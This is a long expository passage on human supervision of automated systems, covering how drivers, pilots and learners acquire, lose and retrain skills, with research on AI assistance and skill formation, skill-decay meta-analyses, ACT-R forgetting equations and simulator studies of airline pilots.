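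Supervising a car that rarely fails only partly provides the regular environment that learning requires. Some problems have visible causes, such as road works, worn lane markings or a tunnel, and drivers can learn to expect them. But a sensor or software fault may give no sign until the car does something wrong. A software update can also change how the car behaves in a familiar place, making old cues misleading.

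A bigger problem is that drivers get few chances to learn from the system's mistakes. If a driver covers 10,000 km a year with the automation on, and the system makes a serious mistake without warning once every 20,000 km, the driver will see one such mistake every two years on average. The chance of seeing none in the first year is about 60%. If there are ten equally common kinds of mistake, the driver will see each kind about once in twenty years. Making the system ten times more reliable would improve safety, but the driver would then see each kind only about once in two hundred years.

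Supervisors can learn the wrong lesson from uneventful trips. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, his examinations made his predictions come true. Looking at a phone, like skipping a mirror check, usually has no consequence and so comes to seem safe, though the supervisor does not cause the outcome as the physician did.

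A person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They mention firefighters at a skyscraper fire who had had no opportunity to learn about the unexpected damage they faced to the structure's heat shielding. A driver supervising an automated car may be very good at judging when it will struggle with a merging lorry but not know what a failing radar looks like. People can't use their confidence to tell the difference, because a guess can feel as right as a skilled intuition.

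Training can supply some of the missing experience. Kahneman and Klein describe nurces in neonatal intensive care who recognised dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature, then built a course to teach the cues to new nurses. A carmaker could do something similar with recordings from its whole fleet, showing new drivers in an afternoon failures that one person would take decades to encounter. Such a course can't prepare anyone for a failure that nobody has recorded or imagined.

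### The dispute over deliberate practice

Psychologists have long argued about how much deliberate practice explains differences in performance, and the answer partly determines how much a supervisor can gain from better practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. The average correlation between the amount of deliberate practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variance in performance associated with practice, which was about 12% overall but differed greatly between fields.

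| Field | Results combined | Participants | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | less than 1% |

Macnamara and colleagues also sorted the activities by predictability. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities, such as running, and only 4% for unpredictable ones. Their example of an unpredictable activity, handling an aviation emergency, is close to what a supervisor has to do.

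Ericsson objected mainly that much of what they had counted was not deliberate practice. They had defined it as structured activity created to improve performance, which included lectures, flying aeroplanes and watching sport on television. In one of the studies, state-level athletes had watched their sport on television for nearly twice as many hours as international athletes, but the international athletes had received eight times as many hours of individual coaching. Adding such activities together hides the difference that the theory predicts.

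Ericsson and Harwell reanalyzed the same studies, keeping only those that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice and for reproducible performance. The share of variance in performance explained by practice rose to 29%, and to 61% after they corrected for measurement error. The correction divides the share by the reliability of the practice measure and of the performance measure, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They put the reliability of people's estimates of past practice at 0.6. If the reliability of the performance measure is 0.8, for instance, 29% becomes 0.29 / (0.6 × 0.8), or about 60%. The 61% figure therefore depends heavily on how accurately people remember their practice.

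There is reason to be cautious about that correction. If poor memory were hiding a strong relationship, studies in which people logged their practice as they went should show a stronger relationship than studies that relied on memory. Macnamara and colleagues found the opposite. Practice explained 5% of the variance in the log studies and 20% in those that asked people to recall their practice in interviews, although the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, also repeated the 1993 study of violinists with a double-blind procedure and did not reproduce its core finding. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* goes further and questions whether the theory is still testable.

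The low figure for professions does not imply that training supervisors is pointless. Macnamara and colleagues were studying differences in accumulated practice, so they left out experiments that compared trained with untrained people. If every trainee at an airline gets the same forty hours in a simulator, hours of practice will explain none of the differences between them, even if they all improve greatly. The figure also comes from only seven results, covering programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers.

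Ericsson and his critics both objected to treating a number of practice hours as proof of competence, Ericsson because the hours can include poor practice, and his critics because people who practise equally still differ in skill. General mental ability may explain some of that difference. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, report that it predicts job performance even after extensive experience. An airline or a power company can therefore select its supervisors for ability as well as train them, but a carmaker can't choose who buys its cars.

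### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Skill decay can only happen to someone who once had the skill. A driver with fifteen years' experience who now uses automation every day may become rusty, but a driver who has used it since passing the test may never have learned the skill. Both may do equally badly in a takeover test. The experienced driver's earlier results, if anyone recorded them, would show the decline, whereas the new driver has no earlier results and no memory of doing the task well. Refresher training may restore the experienced driver's skill, but the new driver needs full training.

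BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, commissioned the Technical University of Munich to examine how automation affects the skills of learner and novice drivers. According to BASt's *Driving skills and vehicle automation* (2019), earlier research had largely assumed experienced drivers, and the effect on beginners was mostly unknown. The project's main result was a list of research needs rather than a measurement of skill loss.

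If the car steers and controls its speed for 60% of the distance, a new driver has to travel 2,500 miles to get the 1,000 miles of manual practice that TRL thought might matter most. That practice will also leave out some kinds of driving. A driver who switches the system on at every motorway entrance could drive for two years and still have almost no experience of steering at high speed.

Experiments on schoolwork show that help can interfere with learning. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students who could have an AI tool solve the practice problems did better on those problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. A third group used an AI tutor that probed their knowledge instead of giving them answers, and they did no worse on the unaided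 test than the students without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments. Help often improves people's performance while they have it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on the form of the help. This may be partly because people do less of the work when help is available. In a study reported in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, students who could use AI whenever they wanted learned less and practised less.

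People can also learn from assistance. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with an AI writing tool improved people's later writing. People who only saw a cover letter written by AI did as well as those who had practised with the tool, which suggests that they learned from a good example. A novice driver might likewise learn something from watching an automated car keep a sensible distance. But watching the car take a bend smoothly gives the driver no practice at steering, whereas someone reading a letter can see all of its wording.

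### Programmers learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire the skills they need to check a machine's work if the machine helps them from the start. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half to work without one. Both groups could search the web.

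Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. The assistant could see each person's code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is 0.74 standard deviations and about 15% of the available points (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%). If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, though all 26 of its members completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

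The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to a supervisor's work. Based on their screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin suggest that AI users got less practice fixing errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors and had to sort them out, while the median AI user ran into only one.

The AI users did not all work in the same way. From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns.

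| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
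| Repeatedly had the assistant find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who scored well had tried to understand the code, even if the assistant had written it. Typing out the assistant's code by hand did not seem to help, since people who did so scored much the same as those who pasted it. But these comparisons are much weaker than the one between the two main groups, because the participants chose their own way of working and some of the groups are tiny. The two people who scored 86% may simply have been more curious or better programmers.

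The session took about an hour, so the experiment does not show what happens over months of work. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from tools that do whole tasks with less human involvement, but they did not test one. Debugging also gives people time to think and requires no manual control. The experiment therefore supports a concern about how supervisors acquire cognitive skill, but it does not show whether steering skill suffers in the same way.

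In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. An instructor who wants learners to practise by hand therefore can't just ask them to leave the automation off.

### Learners who do not notice the gap

People who learn with help may also fail to notice what they haven't learned, because they judge themselves by results that include the machine's contribution. A trainee radiologist who finds nearly every tumour with an AI system marking the images has little reason to suspect a weakness that shows only when the system is unavailable or wrong. Someone who has stopped doing a task at least knows they are out of practice, but an assisted learner still does the task every day.

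This argument is plausible but needs more evidence. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's awareness of their own thinking as an open question. In the programming experiment, the AI group did rate their own learning lower than the other group did, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these answers after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. An unaided test during training could likewise show new supervisors what they don't know before a real failure does.

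### A takeover course for 48 new drivers

China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train the users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what such training might include in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. The participants were 24 men and 24 women with an average age of 22. All had held a licence for no more than a year, had driven less than 5,000 km in the past year and had never used driver assistance. After a short practice drive with one takeover request, they joined one of three groups of 16.

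The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. The knowledge-and-attitude group also discussed recent crashes and learned what a Level 3 system can and can't do and how a demanding task delays a person's return to driving. They then studied accident cases and China's liability rules, to make their own responsibility clear.

The practice group received all of this and also rehearsed takeovers. An instructor taught them to leave the other task and scan the road and mirrors, switch off the automation with the pedal, wheel or button, then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They repeated the takeover four times in the simulator and got feedback after each attempt on their speed and accuracy. This training meets several of Ericsson's criteria, although four repetitions is very little practice.

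In the test, each driver had to take over four times on a simulated road with a 120 km/h speed limit. A voice announced road works or dense fog 6 or 10 seconds ahead. Before each announcement, the driver was doing either two-digit sums, which they could pause, or a memory task that continued at its own pace. Wang and colleagues recorded gaze, reaction time, braking, speed, lane position, heart rate, trust and perceived workload.

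Both trained groups looked back at the road sooner than the baseline group and switched off the automation about 0.8 seconds sooner, which is a useful gain with a 6-second time budget. Practice added nothing to this gain, since the group that had only lessons and discussion was just as fast. Wang and colleagues think a stronger sense of responsibility explains the improvement. They cite an earlier study in which training about responsibility led to faster takeovers than training about the system's limits.

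The case for rehearsal depends on the other measures. Drivers in the practice group stayed an average of 11 cm closer to the centre of the lane than those in the baseline group (95% confidence interval 1 to 23 cm). But they did not differ significantly from the knowledge-and-attitude group, so the experiment does not show that the rehearsals themselves improved steering. The clearest benefit of practice was that drivers rated their workload 1.6 points lower on a 20-point scale than the knowledge-and-attitude group did. Maximum braking and trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the three groups.

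Practice also changed what drivers did before the takeover request. They looked more at the mirrors and roadsides, glanced less often at the other task and completed fewer sums. This makes their smoother takeovers harder to interpret, because they may have been less distracted when the request came rather than better at recovering from distraction. The change also reduces the main attraction of Level 3, which is that the driver can do something else. The practice group also had more training time. With so many measures, a few of the weaker differences could be due to chance.

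A voice announced every takeover and gave the reason, so the drivers did not have to detect or diagnose a failure. An announced takeover satisfies Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than any other situation a supervisor may face, because the cue is unmistakable and an instructor can repeat it at will. The course did not test the harder case of a car that drifts out of its lane without warning.

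Wang and colleagues measured performance only immediately after the training, and they call for follow-up sessions weeks or months later. Retention matters because a driver may not face an urgent request until months after the course.

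## Estimating how fast an unused skill fades

Scheduling refresher training requires an estimate of how much skill a supervisor will lose between the course and the first real takeover. Most research on skill decay tests people who learned a task and then stopped doing it completely. Supervisors who work beside the automation every day still practice parts of the job, so estimating their skill loss requires separate evidence.

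### Four months without flying

In the classic aviation experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught two groups to fly on instruments in an aircraft simulator. They gave one group twice as much training as the other and tested both again after four months without practice. The trainees' memory for procedures, which are separate steps carried out in order, had declined enough to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft held up much better. Some of the losses in control were statistically significant, but none was large enough to matter operationally.

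According to the Flight Safety Foundation, regulators used this research to help decide how recently a pilot must have flown. The Foundation describes the fading skills broadly, as recalling and keeping track of steps, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations. But the clearest loss was in procedures, and the ability to diagnose a fault may fade at a different rate. A single four-month interval also can't show whether people lose most of a skill in the first week or the last.

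### Combining the studies

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results covering 8,719 people. For each result, they subtracted the average score at the later test from the average score straight after training, then divided the difference by the standard deviation. A loss of 1 on this scale takes someone who was average after training down to about the 16th percentile of newly trained people.

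Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for hands-on skills. The table gives average losses in standard deviations, and Tatel's figures are for losses in accuracy.

| Time without practice | All tasks (Arthur and colleagues) | Results | Hands-on skills (Tatel) | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
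| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 | 0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 | 0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 | 0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 | 1.12 | 6 |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 | 3 | 2.51 | 7 |

(Tatel's first row also includes tests on the day of training.) Neither set of losses rises steadily. People don't recover a skill by going another month without practice, so the dips must come from differences between the studies in each row. The gap between the two analyses in the first week suggests that tasks relying more on knowledge caused much of the early loss in the older one, although the analyses also used different sets of studies.

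Arthur and colleagues' summary gives a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, rather than the 1.27 in their table. A loss of 1.4 means that the average person now does worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Arthur and colleagues misread this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, but the figure doesn't measure what percentage of the skill is left.

A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), grew out of Tatel's dissertation and used 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. In the dissertation, Tatel predicts that accuracy falls by 0.72 standard deviations after six months and 1.18 after a year.

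These are averages over very different tasks. In Tatel's accuracy data, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in true effects between studies. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation of 0.65, so a new study with a six-month gap could plausibly find anything from a loss of 2 to a small gain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of only 0.38, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap.

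### Why procedures fade faster than steering

In Arthur and colleagues' analysis, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which include problem solving and decision making, and 0.75 on physical ones. This agrees with the 1971 experiment. It also qualifies Bainbridge's argument that gain and timing are particularly vulnerable, since over a few months people seem to forget procedures first.

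One likely reason that steering skill fades more slowly than memory for procedures is that steering gives more practice. A minute of steering involves dozens of small corrections, whereas running through a checklist gives only one attempt at each step. Each correction also follows from what the car has just done, while the steps of a procedure can be arbitrary, so remembering the third may not help with the fourth. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a forgotten step counts as an error while slightly unsteady steering may not. Diagnosis has the further disadvantage that supervisors see few faults and may never have learned it well.

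One of Arthur and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. People lost 1.04 on continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, but only 0.71 on fixed sequences, such as preflight checks. The researchers suspect that an imbalance in their data explains the difference. Their continuous category also includes problem solving, and 85 of its 120 results came from cognitive tasks, compared with 24 of the 58 results for fixed sequences. The continuous tasks also had more accuracy scores, which fell further than speed scores. If the effects of these two imbalances add up, they account for about 0.30 of the 0.33 gap, so the researchers are probably right.

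Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the period without practice. Mental rehearsal helps most with cognitive tasks, so a supervisor who regularly thinks through emergency procedures may lose less skill than these figures suggest.

### Why extra practice protects

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a procedure without a mistake, another ten would be 100% overlearning. The extra attempts strengthen the link between a situation and the right response, give the trainee more feedback, and make the skill more automatic. They may also reduce anxiety when the trainee is later tested.

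Earlier reviewers thought overlearning mattered most for retention. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included the amount of overlearning, and those amounts varied little. People also keep getting faster after they stop making errors, so a single faultless attempt is a poor sign that they have finished learning, and some of what researchers call overlearning may be ordinary learning.

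The protection that extra practice gives a skill can run out. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The researchers retested them between a day and two years later. More practice led to better tracking overall, but after two years there was no difference between the two groups.

### An equation for forgetting

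ACT-R, a theory of memory and problem solving developed mainly by the psychologist John Anderson, adds the term for time away that the power law of practice lacks. As Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, explains, the theory separates facts from the if-then rules that people use to act on them. The strength of a fact in memory, before any help from the surrounding context, is its base-level activation:

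B = ln(Σ t^(−d))

Here t is the time since one practice of the fact, and the sum runs over all the practices. The decay rate d sets how quickly the contribution of each practice shrinks, and ln is the natural logarithm. A second formula, which the course notes *KT Learning Lab 5* explain, turns activation into the probability P of recalling the fact:

P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − B) / s))

The threshold τ is the activation at which the chance of recall is one half. The noise s represents random variation in activation, and a smaller s makes recall drop more sharply as activation falls past the threshold.

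Suppose an operator has to remember which valve to close first when a pump fails, and practiced this ten times 30 days ago. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020) recommends d = 0.5 for most tasks. With that value, τ = 0, s = 0.4 and time in days, each practice contributes 30^(−0.5), or 0.183, so the ten add up to 1.83. The natural logarithm of 1.83 is 0.60, which gives an 82% chance of recall.

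| Practice history | Sum | B | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten practices 30 days ago | 1.83 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Ten practices 180 days ago | 0.75 | −0.29 | 32% |
| Ten practices 180 days ago and one yesterday | 1.75 | 0.56 | 80% |
| The same operator 30 days later, with no more practice | 0.87 | −0.14 | 41% |

One refresher the day before adds more to the sum than all ten old practices together, but most of the benefit is gone after a month. An examiner who tests operators the day after a refresher will therefore overestimate how well they will perform for the rest of the year.

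The equation also gives a reason for overlearning. With d = 0.5, doubling the number of practices quadruples the time before recall falls to any given level.

### Adding the spacing of practice

For a test six months later, this simple form predicts nearly the same result whether someone practiced ten times in one afternoon or ten times over two weeks. People usually remember more after spaced practice. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) cite reviews that often found this benefit for both verbal memory and skill learning, though longer gaps between practices did not help in every study. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) describes one correction, in which the decay rate of each practice depends on how active the memory was when that practice took place.

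The equation also does not cover motor skill. It can estimate whether the operator will remember which valve to close, but not whether they will turn it by the right amount. It also applies to only one fact at a time. If a procedure has five steps and the operator has an 82% chance of remembering each, the chance of remembering all five is only 37%, assuming that no step reminds the operator of the next and there is no checklist.

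The Predictive Performance Equation, which researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed, builds spacing in. According to *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, it combines elements of ACT-R and other earlier models. Its measure of activation is

M = N^c × T^(−d)

where N is the number of practices and c is a learning rate, usually 0.1. T is an average of the times since each practice, with more weight on recent ones. The decay rate now depends on the gaps between practices:

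d = b + m × (average of 1 / ln(gap + e))

The constant e is about 2.718, and researchers choose b and m to fit a learner's results. With time in seconds, a gap of five minutes counts as 0.18 in the average and a gap of a week counts as 0.08, so longer gaps lower the decay rate. The model then converts M into a predicted performance score with the same kind of formula that ACT-R uses for recall.

Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark report that researchers have validated the equation on tasks ranging from learning word pairs to medical skills training. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020) also says it fits data on spacing very well. Because the equation works from a learner's own record, it can help plan a personal training schedule. But its fitted parameters are hard to interpret. *Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* explains that they are correlated, and a change in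 one can make up for a change in another. Two supervisors with different values of b may therefore forget at the same rate.

### From an estimate to a refresher interval

To turn a forgetting curve into a schedule, a training manager chooses the lowest acceptable chance of recall and works out when the curve reaches it. For n practices at about the same time, the ACT-R equations give

t = (n / exp(τ + s × ln(P / (1 − P))))^(1/d)

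With the values from the valve example, an operator who has practised ten times falls to 80% after 33 days. A 90% standard would require a refresher after 17 days. With twenty practices, the operator would stay above 80% for 132 days.

These intervals are very sensitive to the decay rate. If d is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the 33-day interval becomes 79 days, and if d is 0.6, it becomes 18 days. Suppose a team includes one operator with a d of 0.4 and another with a d of 0.6, and the manager schedules everyone's refresher at 33 days. By then the slower forgetter has a 91% chance of recalling the step and the faster one has a 63% chance. Their average of 77% is close to the standard, although one operator is well above it and the other is well below.

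Estimates of how fast cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) skills fade can differ widely. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students who retained 90% of their skills after one month, 74% after 18 months and 62% after 30 months. On that basis, some researchers suggested retraining every 18 to 24 months to keep at least 70%. The paper also cites a study that found a significant decline after only six weeks. Both results can be true, because a decline can be significant long before skills fall to 70%.

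The percentage of a skill retained also doesn't measure whether the person was good enough to start with. In *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR*, only 27% of participants performed adequately right after a two-hour course. A schedule that preserved 70% of what the others had learned would not make them competent.

Laboratory results may not transfer to a job either, and 88% of the results in Arthur and colleagues' analysis came from laboratories. Tatel found that accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial tasks than on real ones, so laboratory figures may exaggerate the loss of a particular skill. But a job requires several skills at once, often in unfamiliar conditions. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 2.07 when the later test differed from the training, such as by taking place somewhere else, compared with 0.94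 when the conditions matched. Only four results support the larger figure, but people rarely take over from an automated system in conditions like those they trained in.

Some experiments also average people's scores over several attempts at the later test, but people can relearn the task during those attempts. Tatel therefore argues that researchers need to separate what people retained from what they relearned. An average can hide a poor first attempt, and a supervisor may get only one attempt at an urgent takeover.

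### Decay curves for airline pilots

Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes forgetting curves for airline pilots and uses them to support simulator practice every three months. The formula is

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

where R(0) is the pilot's skill at the last practice, R(t) is the skill t months later, and λ is the monthly forgetting rate. Leonidov sets λ at 0.05 for motor skills and 0.173 for cognitive ones, and treats 80% of the original skill as the minimum. Motor skills reach that minimum after 4.5 months and cognitive skills after 1.3.

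Cognitive skills probably fade faster, but Leonidov's numbers are unreliable. Leonidov cites a 30% decline in cognitive skills over four months, then calculates λ from a 50% decline. Using 30% would give a rate of 0.089 and an interval of 2.5 months, nearly twice as long as Leonidov's. The 30% figure is also doubtful, because Leonidov attributes it to a 2014 experiment in which Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator but did not measure decline over four months without practice.

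The recommended schedule doesn't follow from the curve either. Leonidov lists 2.5 to 3 months as the interval that keeps average pilots above 80%, but the formula gives 1.3 months. On the same curve, cognitive skill falls to 59% after three months. Leonidov accepts that training every month or so may be impractical, and proposes classroom exercises and more hand-flying on ordinary flights to compensate. That may be sensible, but the model doesn't show it would be enough.

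Leonidov also assumes the shape of the curve. If pilots keep 70% of a skill after four months, his exponential formula leaves them with 34% after a year, while a power curve through the same point, (1 + t)^(−0.22) with t in months, leaves them with 57%. To find out which curve is closer, researchers would have to test separate groups of pilots after different gaps, because testing the same pilots repeatedly would give them practice. Leonidov acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposed programme on pilots.

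## Testing whether automation has eroded a skill

A forgetting curve predicts how much skill a supervisor might lose, but finding out whether automation has eroded a skill requires a test. It is hard to design one that rules out other explanations.

### What a convincing test needs

Participants have to do the task without the automation, because a smooth landing with the autopilot on is no evidence that the pilot can still land by hand.

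Researchers also need something to compare the results with. The best comparison is an earlier score from the same person, ideally from before the automation arrived, because a low score alone doesn't show that the person has lost anything. A group of similar people who kept working by hand is useful too, because it shows what would have happened anyway. With both, researchers can estimate the erosion E by subtracting one group's loss from the other's:

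E = (A₁ − A₂) − (C₁ − C₂)

A₁ and A₂ are the average scores of the automation group before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are those of the comparison group. Suppose drivers who use automation fall from 80 points to 70 over a year, while drivers who don't use it fall from 80 to 76, perhaps because the second test was slightly harder. The automation then accounts for 6 of the 10 points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the automation, which is easier to believe if researchers assigned people to them at random.

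When researchers compare performance before and after automation, the work must otherwise stay the same, or they must correct for the change. If an airline introduces a new autopilot and a busier timetable in the same month, tiredness could explain a drop in its pilots' performance. If a hospital introduces AI just as it starts seeing healthier patients, its doctors will find less disease however carefully they look.

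A study that finds a clear loss has shown skill decay, but to attribute the decay to automation it must also show that automation took the practice away. Pilots on ten-hour flights, for example, make few landings whatever equipment the aircraft has. No study of pilots, doctors or drivers seems to meet all of these requirements, though some come fairly close.

### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots without their automation

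The best-known test of airline pilots is by Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen working pilots of the Boeing 747-400, a long-range airliner, volunteered to fly a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each was responsible for all the flying. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

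To test hand control, Casner and colleagues had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways. In one, the autopilot flew. In another, the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the hardest, they had neither and flew using the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. The researchers counted an error when the plane strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or drifted so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. The table shows the results for the arrival, the part of the flight before the final approach.

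| Errors during the arrival | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the pilots made few errors on the approach. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying on raw data, so Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skill declines somewhat but mostly survives long disuse. They suspected that some of the speed errors came from pilots misunderstanding the automatic throttle when the autopilot was off.

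The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, in which they break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed 12 times out of 32, and in the other only twice. According to the paper's text, the worse result came when they flew with the flight director, but the table appears to list it under raw data, which would be less surprising.

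The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. All 16 had trained considerably in this method when they learned to fly, but none still practised it. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Four set the wrong final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, seven misjudged when to break off the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

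Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
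|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

During the airspeed fault, nearly all the pilots worked out what was wrong, but nearly all also flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls when the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half had at most two warnings, and the other half had four to thirteen. A test that scored only detection and diagnosis would have rated these pilots highly.

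Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, except during the instrument faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Mind-wandering had no such relationship with hand control. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and may lose them if they don't.

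That explanation is plausible but goes well beyond the data. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The answers also come from a single day, so they are only indirect evidence of what the pilots had been doing for years. A pilot who slept badly might daydream more and make more mistakes without having lost any skill.

The experiment also had no earlier score or comparison group. Erosion is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because every pilot had once learned the method and none had kept practicing it. It is a weaker explanation for the stall warnings, because nobody tested pilots of an older 747 with little automation, and they might have done just as badly with every airspeed indicator wrong.

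### Fine control and recent practice

Volunteers are a problem in research of this kind, because pilots who doubt their own flying are unlikely to offer to demonstrate it. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, avoided most of this bias by having a large European airline put randomly chosen pilots on the schedule for the experiment. (Two who reported sick had to be replaced by volunteers.)

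Twenty-seven long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers flew a 45-minute scenario into Munich. The autopilot and flight director stopped working after a missed approach, so the pilots had to land on raw data. The instrument landing system sends out radio beams that mark the correct path to the runway, and the cockpit display shows in dots how far the aircraft is from that path. The licensing limit is one dot in any direction.

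Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limit and would have failed a licence check, compared with two of the 30 first officers. With counts this small, that difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 on Fisher's exact test). But the captains' typical deviation was about two and a half times the first officers' sideways and more than twice theirs vertically, and those differences were far too large to be due to chance. The captains also varied much more than the first officers did, so rank was a poor guide to how well a particular captain could land.

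Any of several differences between the captains and the first officers could have widened the gap between them. Recent practice was an obvious one. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. The captains were also twenty years older on average, and their simulated aircraft, the Airbus A340, was more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. The first officers' most recent simulator training had reportedly included manual flying, while the captains' had concentrated more on decisions.

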